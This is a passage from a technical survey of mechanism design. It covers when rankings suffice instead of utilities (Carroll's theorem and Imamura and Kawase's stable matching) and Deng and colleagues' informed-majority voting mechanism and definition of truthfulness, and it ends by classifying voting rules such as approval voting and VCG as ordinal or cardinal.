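The designer can reach this goal by letting the person choose between two coin flips, one between A and D and the other between B and C. Someone with ranking A, D, B, C chooses the first flip, since A is better than B and D is better than C. Someone with ranking B, C, A, D chooses the second, since B is better than A and C is better than D. With the ranking A, B, C, D, the choice depends on utilities. If they are (10, 9, 8, 0), the first flip has an expected utility of 5 and the second 8.5, so the person chooses the second. If they are (10, 2, 1, 0), the first still has an expected utility of 5 but the second has 1.5, so the person chooses the first.

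A mechanism that asks only for rankings cannot reach the goal. If it gives everyone who reports A, B, C, D the coin flip between A and D, a person with that ranking and utilities (10, 9, 8, 0) will report B, C, A, D instead. If it gives them the coin flip between B and C, a person with utilities (10, 2, 1, 0) will report A, D, B, C.

This problem arises only when the goal involves lotteries and allows more than one result for some combination of rankings. If a single lottery is acceptable for each combination of rankings, utilities already have no effect on the result of any mechanism that reaches the goal. If lotteries are never acceptable, Carroll shows that the designer can again ask for rankings alone.

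Suppose lotteries are allowed but never required, so the designer has only a list of acceptable outcomes for each combination of rankings and does not mind how they are mixed. The problem then disappears with one person but can remain with several, because keeping everyone honest can force the designer to use lotteries. In an example with two people and eight outcomes, a cycle of eight inequalities forces every probability to be one half. Carroll then adds a third person whose choice between two such lotteries depends on utilities, and no ordinal mechanism can reach the goal.

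### When other people know something about your utilities

Carroll's main theorem removes the problem by requiring the mechanism to work even when people know their own rankings but their utilities depend on what others know. For example, a voter may be sure which candidate she prefers, while other voters have information about minor policies that would affect how strongly she prefers that candidate. Carroll argues that this assumption fits the usual reason for asking only for rankings, that people find it hard to work out their own preferences over lotteries.

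We can see the effect in the four-outcome example by calling the person Ann and adding a second person, Ben. Ann ranks A over B over C over D, and Ben ranks A over D over B over C. Ben has private news about B and C. If the news is good, Ann's utilities for A, B, C and D are (10, 9, 8, 0), and if it is bad, they are (10, 2, 1, 0). In an ex post equilibrium, Ann's honest report must be best for her whatever Ben's news is.

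If the news is good, the mechanism must flip a coin between B and C, because otherwise Ann would do better by claiming the ranking B, C, A, D. If the news is bad, the mechanism must flip between A and D. But Ben prefers the flip between A and D in both cases, so he will always report bad news. The choice between coin flips worked only because Ann knew her own utilities.

Carroll proves that this happens in general when there are at least two people and nobody is ever indifferent between two outcomes. If the designer can reach a goal in ex post equilibrium no matter how people's utilities depend on one another's information, an ordinal mechanism can reach it too. In the ordinal mechanism, ranking outcomes honestly is a dominant strategy because it gives each person a lottery that stochastically dominates any they could get by lying.

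The proof uses small changes in utilities. Suppose Ben's utilities are $u$ if he has one type and $u+w$ if he has another, and that the mechanism gives lottery $p$ in the first case and $q$ in the second. Honesty requires $u\cdot p\ge u\cdot q$ and $(u+w)\cdot q\ge(u+w)\cdot p$. Adding these inequalities gives

$$w\cdot(q-p)\ge 0,$$

so the lottery can only move in a direction that $w$ favours. Carroll builds a chain of situations in which Ann's type and Ben's type change in turn. Because each person's utilities can depend on the other's type, several routes with different values of $w$ can connect the same two ends. With three outcomes, the changes

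$$(\delta,-\delta,0),\qquad(0,\delta,-\delta),\qquad(-\delta,0,\delta)$$

are enough. Let $d$ be the difference between the lotteries at the two ends. Each of the three changes must give a non-negative number when multiplied by $d$, but the changes add up to zero, so all three numbers must be zero. That makes the three components of $d$ equal. They also add up to zero, because $d$ is the difference between two lotteries, so $d$ itself is zero. The mechanism gives the same lottery at both ends.

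Carroll chooses the ends so that a person's utilities for the best, middle and worst outcomes are close to (1, 0, 0) at one end and (1, 1, 0) at the other. If honesty is best at both ends, it maximizes both the chance of the best outcome and the chance of avoiding the worst, up to a small error that vanishes as the utilities approach these extremes. Maximizing both chances is the test for stochastic dominance.

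Taking this limit also requires assuming that a lottery is acceptable if acceptable lotteries come arbitrarily close to it. Suppose a person who ranks B over A over C must get B, while one who ranks A over B over C must get a lottery that gives both A and C a positive chance. A 95 percent chance of A is enough to keep someone with utilities of 10 for A, 9 for B and 0 for C from asking for B. For any finite list of utility functions with this ranking, some chance of A below 100 percent is enough, but no single chance below 100 percent is enough for every such function.

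The theorem holds even if other people's information can change a person's utilities only slightly compared with the differences in utility between outcomes. But each ranking must be compatible with several utility functions. The conclusion can fail if the designer knows which utility function goes with each ranking, apart from the effect of other people's information.

### Indifference, lotteries and beliefs

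Requiring strict rankings is a serious restriction. In school choice, an outcome assigns every student to a school, and a student may not care where the others go. If Ben did not care which coin flip Ann got, he would have no reason to misreport his news, and the mechanism could use it. Carroll gives an example with three people in which such indifference lets a cardinal mechanism achieve a goal that no ordinal mechanism can.

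Carroll can allow indifference by dropping the assumption that people maximize expected utility. An ordinal mechanism works for anyone who prefers a lottery to any other that it stochastically dominates, including people who violate that assumption, like those in Allais's example. If the designer wants the mechanism to work for these people too, and wants honesty to be best whatever people believe about one another's types, an ordinal mechanism is again enough, whether or not rankings are strict.

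This version needs only one family of preferences over lotteries, in which people give too much or too little weight to bad outcomes. At one extreme, worst outcomes with a total probability of $p$ get a weight of $p^2$, so an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5. Carroll mixes the lotteries in question with a much more likely middling outcome, which makes the bad outcomes almost irrelevant, so only the chance of a good outcome matters. Varying the middling outcome then gives each of the conditions for stochastic dominance. The proof relies on extreme preferences, and Carroll leaves open whether milder departures from expected utility would be enough.

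The approach comes from Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who asked a similar question about beliefs in 2005. If a designer can reach a goal whatever people believe about one another, can a mechanism in which beliefs play no role also reach it? Carroll asks the same question about utilities. In both cases, it is easy to show that the answer is yes when the goal allows only one outcome or lottery for each combination of types. The question is harder when the goal allows more than one.

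Carroll keeps ex post equilibrium instead of modelling beliefs because most work on ordinal mechanisms with lotteries uses dominant strategies. No similar theorem is available for Bayesian incentive compatibility. There are counterexamples when people's utilities don't depend on each other's information. When they do, even the easy direction fails, because a goal that an ordinal mechanism can reach may become unreachable.

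Ehlers and colleagues justify rankings differently from Carroll. They restrict the mechanism and conclude that it must be ordinal. Their theorems hold even when there is only one person, who knows their own utilities. Carroll allows abrupt changes in the outcome, but needs at least two people and a mechanism that works under every form of dependence. Carroll's conclusion is also weaker, since Carroll shows only that some ordinal mechanism reaches the same goal, not that every successful mechanism is ordinal.

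The main objection to Carroll's theorem is that few designers need so much robustness. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that when payments are possible and people's values depend on one another's information, truthful reporting is usually an ex post equilibrium only in mechanisms that ignore all reports. Carroll accepts that the theorem can also be read negatively, as suggesting that designers who want less robustness may lose something by asking only for rankings.

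Carroll illustrates this with four people who all rank objects A, B, C and D in that order. A fair ordinal mechanism can do little except assign the objects at random. But the designer could offer a second plan, which divides A and D at random between the first two people and B and C between the other two, and adopt it only if all four prefer it. If the first two have utilities (10, 2, 1, 0), the second plan raises their expected utility from 3.25 to 5. If the others have (10, 9, 8, 0), it raises theirs from 6.75 to 8.5. Everyone has a veto, so nobody has a reason to lie or can end up with lower expected utility than under the random assignment.

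### Finding stable matches from rankings

Rankings can also be enough because the set of desirable outcomes may not depend on utilities at all. *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (Imamura and Kawase, 2026) shows this for markets such as workers and firms or students and schools, where ties are common. Breaking ties at random can leave a worker and a firm who would both gain by shifting a little probability towards each other. It can also make a firm that is indifferent between two workers more likely to get one than the other for no good reason.

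They look for tables of matching probabilities that avoid both problems. But such a table may not determine how much a participant benefits. Suppose a school has two places and wants a diverse class. Students a and b are of the same kind, and c is different. One lottery admits either a and c together or b alone, with equal probability. Another admits either a and b together or c alone, also with equal probability. Each student has a one-in-two chance of admission in both lotteries, so the table is the same, but the school prefers the first lottery because its class of two is mixed.

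Imamura and Kawase value each participant's row or column of probabilities at the highest expected utility that any lottery with those probabilities could give. They assume that utilities are *M♮-concave*, which roughly means that partners are substitutes for one another. Under this assumption, stable and fair tables always exist, and a single lottery can give every participant that highest expected utility.

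They show that all M♮-concave utility functions that rank groups the same way lead to the same set of stable and fair tables, so the designer can find these tables without knowing anybody's utilities. M♮-concavity is essential, because a utility function without it can lead to different choices even if it gives the same ranking.

However, rankings do not always determine which lottery to use. In an example from Imamura and Kawase, a firm hires two of four workers, and each worker has a one-half probability of being hired. The firm can split the workers into two pairs and toss a coin to choose one pair, and there are three ways to split them. The example includes three utility functions that rank groups of workers identically, but each makes a different split worse than the other two. No lottery is best under all three utility functions, so the designer needs some cardinal information to choose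 one.

The theorem takes honest rankings as given and doesn't establish that participants have a reason to be honest. The rankings can also be long. A firm with two places and ten applicants has to rank 56 groups, including the empty one. If a group's value is the sum of its members' values, subject to limits such as a quota for each kind of worker, the firm only has to rank the ten applicants and the option of leaving a place empty. All lotteries that give each applicant the required probability of being hired then give the firm the same expected utility, so choosing among these lotteries no longer requires cardinal information either.

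## 2024: a definition of truthfulness for any mechanism

When a mechanism has people report a ranking or a utility function, it is clear which report is honest. Deng and colleagues wanted to prove that no mechanism could solve the problem of the housing vote in a community with both landlords and tenants, so they needed a definition of truthfulness that also covers votes, scores and every other kind of report.

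### Landlords against tenants

Landlords want the tax accepted in state H and rejected in state L, and tenants want the reverse. Each resident's type, signal and utility function are private, but everybody knows how likely each state is and how common each signal is in each state. The larger group makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the residents. The goal is the informed majority decision, which here means giving the larger group what it wants in both states.

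Suppose that landlords are the larger group, and that signal h again has probability 0.75 in H and 0.5 in L. Under majority voting, let a landlord vote Accept with probability $b$ after h and $a$ after l. The share of landlords who vote for the alternative they really want is

$$0.75b+0.25a \text{ in state H}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.5b-0.5a \text{ in state L}.$$

Two fifths of the first share plus three fifths of the second is $0.6-0.2a$. This weighted average is at most 0.6, so the lower of the two shares is too. Landlords reach 0.6 in both states by always voting Reject after l and voting Accept with probability 0.8 after h. Their preferred alternative then receives at least $0.6\alpha$ of all the votes, even if every tenant votes against it. This is more than half if $\alpha$ is above 5/6.

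In general, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of h in H and L. If $p+q$ is at least 1, the best share that landlords can guarantee is $M = p/(p+q)$, and the threshold for $\alpha$ is $1/(2M)$. If $p+q$ is less than 1, the same formula holds with the probabilities of l in L and H in place of $p$ and $q$.

Above the threshold, landlords who vote this way are in an approximate strong Bayes Nash equilibrium whatever the tenants do, and every such equilibrium leads to the informed majority decision. Below it, majority voting has no strong equilibrium. If 80 percent of the residents are landlords, their best strategy gives the right alternative only 48 percent of all votes, so tenants can get the tax accepted in L by all voting Accept. Landlords can respond by lowering $b$ to 0.6, which brings the vote for acceptance to 56 percent in H and 44 percent in L. But if the tenants then all vote Reject,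 the tax gets only 36 percent of the vote in H and fails. Landlords can raise $b$ to 0.9 to prevent this, but then the tenants can go back to voting Accept.

Landlords and tenants may even want to deviate together. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two landlords and a tenant all vote Accept on signal h and Reject on signal l. The states H and L are equally likely. A landlord gains 1 from acceptance in H and 5 from rejection in L, while the tenant gains 5 from rejection in H and 1 from acceptance in L. If all three ignore their signals and vote Accept with probability one third, the tax becomes less likely to pass in both states. Each landlord's expected utility rises by about 0.31 and the tenant's by about 1.34, although they disagree about the tax in both states.

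Such a deal depends on how strong each side's preferences are. Above the threshold, landlords already get what they want almost every time, so they have almost nothing to gain from a deal. Deng and colleagues also assume that utilities are whole numbers between 0 and some limit $B$. This rules out a tenant who cares so much more than a landlord that even a tiny change in the odds would be worth a lot to them.

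### Moving the cutoff instead of the votes

Deng and colleagues propose a mechanism that works with a smaller majority. Write $P(l\mid L)$ for the probability of signal l in state L, and so on. The mechanism has five steps:

1. Each resident reports a type, a signal and a cutoff, which should equal $P(l\mid L)\,/\,[P(l\mid L)+P(h\mid H)]$.
2. The type that more residents report counts as the majority type.
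3. The median of the reported cutoffs becomes the cutoff for the vote.
4. If the share of l reports is above the cutoff, the mechanism treats the state as L. Otherwise it treats the state as H.
5. The outcome is the alternative that the majority type prefers in that state.

In the example, the cutoff is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 40 percent. If everyone is honest, about 50 percent report l in state L and 25 percent in state H.

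Tenants are less than half the community, so they cannot change the majority type or move the median away from the landlords' answer. They can only distort the share of l reports. In state L they would all report h, leaving a share of $0.5\alpha$, which must stay above 0.4. In state H they would all report l, raising the share to $0.25\alpha+1-\alpha$, which must stay below 0.4. Both conditions hold exactly when $\alpha$ is above 4/5.

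No other cutoff would do better. A cutoff $t$ withstands the tenants if

$$\alpha P(l\mid L) \;>\; t \;>\; 1-\alpha P(h\mid H),$$

and some $t$ meets both conditions only if $\alpha\,[P(l\mid L)+P(h\mid H)]$ is greater than 1. The sum in brackets equals $1+\Delta$, where $\Delta = P(h\mid H)-P(h\mid L)$ measures how much the signals differ between the states. The threshold for $\alpha$ is therefore $1/(1+\Delta)$. Above it, truthful reporting is an approximate strong equilibrium, and Deng and colleagues add that every other such equilibrium of the mechanism also leads to the informed majority decision.

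When landlords are in the majority, the mechanism amounts to a vote in which the tax needs about 60 percent to pass. The designer does not need to know that figure in advance, because the residents supply it. If tenants were in the majority and voted on their signals, the tax would need 40 percent.

The direct mechanism that the revelation principle gives for majority voting is different. It would ask for types and signals and then cast the equilibrium votes, turning a fifth of the landlords' h signals into votes to reject. The landlords' support for acceptance would then be 60 percent in H and 40 percent in L, a gap of 20 percentage points. Moving the cutoff instead keeps the full 25-point gap in their signals between H and L, so more tenants are needed to close it.

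The mechanism in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* also compares the share of signals with a median, but the median is of residents' predictions of that share. Suppose the states are equally likely, 84 percent of the residents are landlords, and the state is H. Landlords with signal h predict that 35 percent of residents will report l, and landlords with signal l predict about 42 percent. Landlords with signal h make up 63 percent of residents, so the median prediction is 35 percent. If all the tenants report l, the actual share is 37 percent, which is above the median, and the mechanism gets the state wrong. With a cutoff of 40 percent, it would get the state right.

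These thresholds describe very large communities. With 1,000 residents, of whom 820 are landlords, tenants who all report h would still get their way in state L about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 residents and the same proportions, they would succeed about 1.4 percent of the time.

Few people could calculate the requested cutoff, so Deng and colleagues suggest a questionnaire. Residents state their preference and signal, then estimate what share of the others will report l and how likely state L is. They give both estimates again as if they had received the opposite signal. If the states are equally likely beforehand, a resident with signal l thinks L has a probability of 2/3 and expects 5/12 of the others to report l. With signal h, the answers would be 2/5 and 7/20. Dividing the difference between the predictions, 1/15, by the difference between the beliefs, 4/15, gives $\Delta$ =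 1/4. The probability of l in state H is then 5/12 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/4, the probability of l in state L is 1/2, and the cutoff is again 0.4.

### A map from type and signal to a report

Questions about types, signals and probabilities have correct answers, so it is clear what honesty means in this mechanism. To show that no other mechanism could work with a smaller majority, Deng and colleagues had to define honesty for mechanisms whose reports may not have such a meaning. They assume that each mechanism comes with a map

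$$\Pi:\ \text{types}\times\text{signals}\to\text{reports}.$$

A resident of type $t$ with signal $s$ is truthful if she sends the report $\Pi(t,s)$. The map $\Pi$ plays the same role as Gibbard's function from preference orderings to honest reports, but it also takes a signal as input.

Deng and colleagues observe that their definition "implicitly implies that the mechanism has to be ordinal". A type here is only landlord or tenant, and the map does not take the utility function as an input, so it specifies at most four truthful reports, one for each combination of type and signal. Two landlords with the same signal must send the same report to be truthful, however much each cares about the result.

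Suppose a mechanism asks residents for their utility functions. One could still supply a map, but it would have to assign the same utility function to every landlord with signal h, which would be false for most of them. So under this definition, accurately reporting one's utilities cannot in general count as truthful.

That makes "ordinal" a property of the map, not of the ballot or the rule for choosing an outcome. Residents might score each alternative from 0 to 10. The mechanism is still ordinal if its map assigns every landlord with signal h a ballot with a 10 for Accept and a 0 for Reject.

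For majority voting, informative voting is truthful under a map that assigns landlords Accept on h and Reject on l, and assigns tenants the opposite. No map can make sincere voting truthful, because two landlords with the same signal can have different sincere votes, as in the earlier example.

The definition also excludes some strategies that do not depend on utilities, because the map assigns one report to each type and signal, not a lottery over reports. Landlords who vote Accept with probability 0.8 after h are not truthful under any map for majority voting, although this is the strategy that protects them when they make up more than 5/6 of the community. A different mechanism could collect their signals and randomize for them, and reporting the signal could then be truthful.

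### Two situations that look the same

Theorem 3 in Deng and colleagues is an impossibility result for truthful reporting. It has four conditions:

- The mechanism is anonymous, so the outcome does not change if residents swap reports.
- The signals are unbiased, meaning that h is as common in H as l is in L. The probability of h is then $\frac12+\frac{\Delta}{2}$ in H and $\frac12-\frac{\Delta}{2}$ in L.
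- The majority's share $\alpha$ is at most $1/(1+\Delta)$.
- The prior probability $\mu$ of state H is strictly between 0 and 1.

Under these conditions, truthful reporting cannot be an ε-strong Bayes Nash equilibrium that leads to the informed majority decision with probability 1, where

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac14\min\{\mu,\,1-\mu\}.$$

This holds for every map and even as the number of residents goes to infinity.

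The tolerance ε is large enough that the theorem does not rely on tiny gains that residents might ignore. If the states are equally likely, ε is 1/8, while the smallest possible difference between two utilities is 1. The proof works equally well if the probability only approaches 1 as the community grows, instead of equalling 1. This weaker requirement allows for the chance that everyone in a finite community receives a misleading signal.

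The proof describes two situations that no anonymous mechanism can reliably tell apart. Suppose that h has probability 0.75 in H and 0.25 in L, so that $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 2/3. There are 600 landlords, who report truthfully, and 400 tenants. The tenants ignore their own signals and all imitate landlords. They have two plans: each tenant copies a landlord with signal h with a probability of either 12.5 percent or 87.5 percent, and otherwise copies a landlord with signal l. The average numbers of h reports are:

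| | State H, tenants copy h 12.5% of the time | State L, tenants copy h 87.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **From landlords** | 450 | 150 |
| **From tenants** | 50 | 350 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 |

Everyone appears to be a landlord, and about half appear to have received h. The exact number varies by chance, but its distributions in the two situations are mirror images, both centred on 500. As the community grows, both come to resemble the same symmetrical bell curve. Deng and colleagues show that the difference between them shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of residents.

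The mechanism must therefore accept the tax with nearly the same probability in both situations. If that probability is at least one half, the tenants choose the 87.5 percent plan and get the tax accepted about half the time or more in L. If it is less than one half, they choose the 12.5 percent plan and get the tax rejected about half the time or more in H. They do not need to know the state. If truthful reporting always gives landlords what they want, the tenants already lose in both states, so neither plan can make them worse off in the other state.

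The tenants can do this only if there are enough of them to hide the difference between the landlords' signals. In general, the lower of the two probabilities is

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\alpha\Delta}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

which would be negative if $\alpha$ were above $1/(1+\Delta)$. Anonymity matters because it leaves the mechanism with only the number of each kind of report. A designer who knew the landlords by name could ask them alone and ignore everybody else.

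When signals are unbiased, however, $p+q$ is 1, so $2M$ equals $1+\Delta$ and the thresholds for majority voting and the new mechanism are the same. The theorem therefore covers only signals for which the new mechanism has no advantage over majority voting. It does not cover the main example, in which the new mechanism lowers the threshold from 5/6 to 4/5.

The argument nevertheless seems to extend to that example. Suppose there are 800 landlords and 200 tenants, and the probability of signal h is 0.75 in state H and 0.5 in state L. There are about 600 h reports in state H if the tenants all copy landlords with signal l, and about 600 in state L if they all copy landlords with signal h. The two distributions have slightly different spreads, with standard deviations of about 12 and 14, but a mechanism's probability of accepting the tax can differ by only about 7 percentage points between the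 two situations. One of the plans therefore succeeds about 46 percent of the time or more. A majority of 4/5 is then not enough for any anonymous mechanism here either, although Deng and colleagues prove this only for unbiased signals.

### Borrowing the revelation argument

Theorem 4 extends the result from truthful reporting to *symmetric* equilibria, in which residents with the same type and signal use the same strategy. That strategy may be random and need not be truthful. Under the same four conditions and with the same ε, no symmetric ε-strong Bayes Nash equilibrium of an anonymous mechanism can guarantee the informed majority decision.

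The proof assumes that some mechanism has such an equilibrium and, as in the revelation principle, converts that mechanism into a direct one where residents report only their type and signal. Groups cannot gain much by lying to the direct mechanism. Landlords already get what they want, so they have no reason to join a deviation, and anything tenants could achieve by lying, they could have achieved by changing their reports in the original mechanism. Truth-telling is therefore an ε-strong equilibrium of an anonymous direct mechanism, which Theorem 3 rules out.

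Symmetry keeps the new mechanism anonymous. Suppose instead that one particular fifth of the landlords always vote Reject and the rest follow their signals. The direct mechanism would have to treat reports from that fifth differently from identical reports by other landlords, so Theorem 3 would no longer apply.

The conversion also requires strategies that do not depend on utilities. Otherwise the direct mechanism would have to take utility functions as input too, which would make it cardinal. Theorem 3 does not cover cardinal mechanisms, so Theorem 4 does not rule out, for example, an equilibrium in sincere votes.

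Asking for utilities probably would not help the designer, though, because tenants can copy those too. Suppose that in the community with 600 landlords, half of them care equally about both mistakes and half care five times as much about L. Let 200 tenants copy each kind, with the same probabilities of claiming h as before. Each kind, including the tenants who copy it, then sends about 250 h reports in state H (225 from landlords and 25 from tenants) and about 250 in state L (75 and 175). The two situations still look the same in a large community. This argument, which Deng and colleagues do not make, suggests that their conclusion does not depend on the mechanism being ordinal, at least when there are many landlords of each kind.

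Both theorems rule out only equilibria that lead to the informed majority decision. A mechanism that ignores all reports and always accepts the tax has many strong equilibria, because no group can change the outcome. The result for majority voting is stronger in this respect, because below its threshold there are no strong equilibria of any kind.

### What the designer may call truthful

The definition does not require the map to reflect honesty in the ordinary sense. A designer could pair majority voting with a map under which landlords vote Accept on l and Reject on h, or one under which everybody votes Accept. Following either map would count as truthful.

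This freedom strengthens an impossibility theorem. Theorem 3 applies to every possible map, so a better account of what an honest vote is would not avoid it. In effect, the theorem rules out every good equilibrium in which residents send a definite report that depends only on their type and signal.

But the same freedom means that a positive result calling a mechanism "truthful" means almost nothing. If a mechanism has an equilibrium of this kind, its designer can choose the map that describes the equilibrium and then announce that truth-telling is an equilibrium. Deng and colleagues do not need to do this for their own mechanism, because its questions have correct answers. Elsewhere in the paper, they call a strategy truthful if it answers all the questions honestly given what the person knows. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it does not apply to a ballot that only asks for a vote.

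The cutoff that their mechanism requests raises another difficulty. The correct cutoff is 0.4 in the example, but it would be different if the signals had other probabilities. It doesn't depend on the resident's type or signal, which are the map's only inputs. If the probabilities are fixed, the map can include the number, so that a landlord with signal h must report "landlord, h, 0.4". But the designer is supposed not to know the probabilities, and so could not write such a map in advance.

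The simplest repair is to give the map a third input, the facts that all residents know: the prior probabilities, how common each signal is in each state, and the size of each group. The mechanism is still ordinal, because none of these facts is a utility function. The impossibility theorems still hold, even for a designer who knows all these facts, because the facts are the same in both of the situations that the mechanism cannot distinguish.

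### When only small groups can coordinate

The paper appeared in October 2024 and won the best paper award at that year's Conference on Web and Internet Economics, according to dblp's *20th WINE 2024*. Later work has mostly taken up its result on majority voting instead of its definition of truthfulness. For example, *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) uses the failure of strong equilibrium in such elections to motivate a weaker concept. A strong equilibrium must withstand joint deviations by groups of any size, but thousands of tenants may be unable to coordinate. The weaker concept considers only groups up to a given size.

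*Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) applies this concept to majority voting below the threshold. With the signals from the main example, majority voting has good equilibria for any landlord share between 2/3 and 5/6, as long as coalitions are limited to fewer than a sixth of the residents.

Suppose that 80 percent are landlords. In the equilibrium, tenants always vote Reject. Landlords vote Accept with probability just above 5/6 after h, and otherwise vote Reject. The tax then gets just over half of all votes in H. Because h is two thirds as common in L as in H, the tax gets about a third of the votes in L. Tenants cannot reduce the Accept vote in H any further, since they already vote Reject. To get the tax accepted in L, they would have to switch a sixth of all votes to Accept, which means organizing five out of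 every six tenants.

As the landlords' share falls towards one half, the largest coalition that such an equilibrium can withstand approaches $\Delta/4$ of the population, or about 6 percent in this example. Even a bare majority can therefore get the alternative it prefers if its opponents are poorly organized. In the equilibrium at that limit, the tenants split evenly between the two alternatives.

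These results concern which equilibria exist, and limiting the size of coalitions keeps bad equilibria stable as well as good ones. For example, if everyone always votes Accept, no small group can change the outcome. *Informed Collective Decision Making via Voting* (Han, 2026), a dissertation that includes a later version of this work, shows how the size of the majority and the largest group that can coordinate determine where each kind of equilibrium occurs.

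## Which mechanisms are ordinal

Deng and colleagues call a mechanism ordinal if a person's ordinal type and signal determine their truthful report. To apply this definition to familiar mechanisms, we must first decide which report counts as truthful. The table below uses the most natural choice for each mechanism, which is the correct answer if the report answers a factual question and otherwise what most people would mean by an honest ballot.

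| Mechanism | What it asks for | What the truthful answer depends on | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | One candidate | The voter's favourite | Ordinal |
| Borda count | A ranking of candidates | The ranking | Ordinal |
| Instant-runoff voting | A ranking of candidates | The ranking | Ordinal |
| Deferred acceptance | A ranking of schools | The ranking | Ordinal |
| Random serial dictatorship | A ranking of objects, or a choice when one's turn comes | The ranking | Ordinal |
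| Majority vote on signals | Accept or Reject | Ordinal type and signal | Ordinal |
| Prediction-based voting | A preference or a signal, and a predicted share of answers | Ordinal type, signal and probabilities that everybody knows | Ordinal |
| Approval voting | Any number of candidates | The ranking and a rule for where to stop | Depends on the rule |
| Range voting | A score for each candidate, such as 0 to 10 | Utilities | Cardinal |
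| Quadratic voting | A number of votes to buy | How much the voter cares, and the chance that a vote matters | Cardinal |
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | A money value for each decision | Those values | Cardinal |
| Market in probability shares | A utility for each object | Utilities | Cardinal |

Random serial dictatorship is another name for random priority, and prediction-based voting is the questionnaire from *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*. Majority voting is ordinal here because honesty in the table means following one's signal rather than voting sincerely.

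### Ordinal does not mean strategy-proof

A mechanism is ordinal if a person's truthful report depends only on how they rank the outcomes, even if they could do better by misreporting. Deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship are ordinal, and ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for students in both. Plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting are also ordinal, although voting honestly is not a dominant strategy when there are three or more candidates.

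Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of their ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. Suppose four people rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and five rank C first. If everyone is honest, B drops out and C beats A by eight votes to four. But if one of A's supporters puts B first, A has only three first places and drops out instead. Those three ballots pass to B, who beats C by seven to five. The voter who lied prefers B to C, so lying got them a better result.

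The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism is strategy-proof but cardinal. The Boston mechanism for school places is ordinal because students submit only a ranking, but in equilibrium that ranking depends on their utilities.

### Where to stop approving

Under approval voting, people vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Brams and Fishburn (1978), in *Approval Voting*, call a ballot *sincere* if, for each candidate it includes, it also includes every candidate the voter likes better. Someone who ranks a over b over c over d can sincerely approve a alone, a and b, or a, b and c. Approving a and c but not b would be insincere.

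*How long is a piece of string?* (2017) counts $m+1$ sincere approval ballots, out of $2^m$ possible ones, for a voter who strictly ranks $m$ candidates. The number of candidates approved determines each sincere ballot. With four candidates, 5 of the 16 possible ballots are sincere, including the two that approve everybody or nobody and so have no effect.

Approval voting has no clear truthful ballot because voters aren't told what approval means. Endriss's *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* also concludes that whether voters are truthful is "not a meaningful question" under this rule, but on the grounds that four candidates can be ranked in 24 ways and 16 ballots cannot express every ranking. That reason is not enough, since a plurality ballot expresses even less and "who is your favourite?" still has a true answer.

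Whether approval voting is ordinal depends on the rule that defines what it means to approve a candidate. "Approve your top two" is ordinal because it uses only the voter's ranking. Wolitzky (2009) considers voters who approve every candidate they prefer to the lottery that would result if they abstained. Suppose that lottery gives A, B and C equal chances of winning. A voter with utilities (10, 9, 0) values it at about 6.3 and approves A and B, while a voter with utilities (10, 1, 0) values it at about 3.7 and approves only A. These voters have the same ranking but approve different candidates, so approval voting is cardinal under this rule.

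For elections that fill several seats, *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020) calls a ballot *complete* if it includes every candidate with positive utility. If leaving a seat empty has zero utility, a ranking that includes the empty seat is enough to identify this ballot.

The choice of voting rule can decide an election. James Buckley won New York's 1970 Senate race with 39 percent of the vote, against 37 percent for Richard Ottinger and 24 percent for Charles Goodell, both more liberal than Buckley. Brams and Fishburn cite an estimate that under approval voting Goodell would have won with approval from about 59 percent of voters, against about 55 percent for each of the other two. Rankings alone are not enough to make such an estimate, because it also depends on how far down their ranking each voter would approve candidates.

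The difficulty disappears when voters sort the candidates into two groups and are indifferent within each. Brams and Fishburn prove that the only undominated ballot for such voters is the one approving everyone in the better group. Approval voting is therefore both ordinal and strategy-proof for them. It is the only single-ballot system without rankings that has this guarantee.

With finer preferences, a voter can do better with an insincere ballot than with any sincere one. Suppose the voter who ranks a over b over c over d expects the others' votes to leave either a and b tied well ahead of c and d, or c and d tied well ahead of a and b. Approving a and c makes a win in the first case and c in the second. No sincere ballot does both. Approving only a leaves c and d tied in the second case, and any sincere ballot that includes c also includes b, which leaves a and b tied in the first.

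This is consistent with Endriss's proof that, under fairly mild assumptions about ties, a voter who knows how everybody else will vote always has a sincere best ballot. Here too, each case has a sincere best ballot, but it differs between cases, and the voter doesn't know which case will arise. Even voters determined to be sincere have a strategic choice to make. *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019) quotes the political scientist Richard Niemi's complaint that having several sincere strategies "almost begs the voter to behave strategically".

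### Numbers that contain no utilities

A report can be a number and still be ordinal. Examples are the predicted share of answers in prediction-based voting and the cutoff in Deng and colleagues' mechanism. Neither number depends on how much the voter cares about the result.

The point at which a voter changes sides can also be ordinal. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* extends its model to more than two states, such as a candidate's quality on a scale from 1 to 10, and lets contingent voters switch at different points on the scale. Suppose the unknown state is the share of flats whose rent the housing tax will raise. One landlord wants the tax if that share is at least 30 percent, and another wants it only if the share is at least 60 percent. Each threshold summarizes which alternative the landlord prefers in each state, so it requires no cardinal utilities.

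The question would be cardinal if we instead asked what share of votes for acceptance in a poll would persuade a landlord to support the tax. The poll is only evidence about the state, so the landlord has to weigh the risks of the two possible mistakes, as in the earlier example of a poll before the vote.

### Paying for a decision

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism* asks each person what every possible decision is worth to them in money, and chooses the decision with the highest total. In the version known as the Clarke mechanism, each person then pays a tax equal to the loss their presence causes the others. If $v_j(d)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for decision $d$, and $d^*$ is the decision chosen, person $i$ pays

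$$\max_d \sum_{j\ne i} v_j(d)\;-\;\sum_{j\ne i} v_j(d^*).$$

The second-price auction and the pivotal mechanism from the experiment in Tokyo and at Purdue are both examples.

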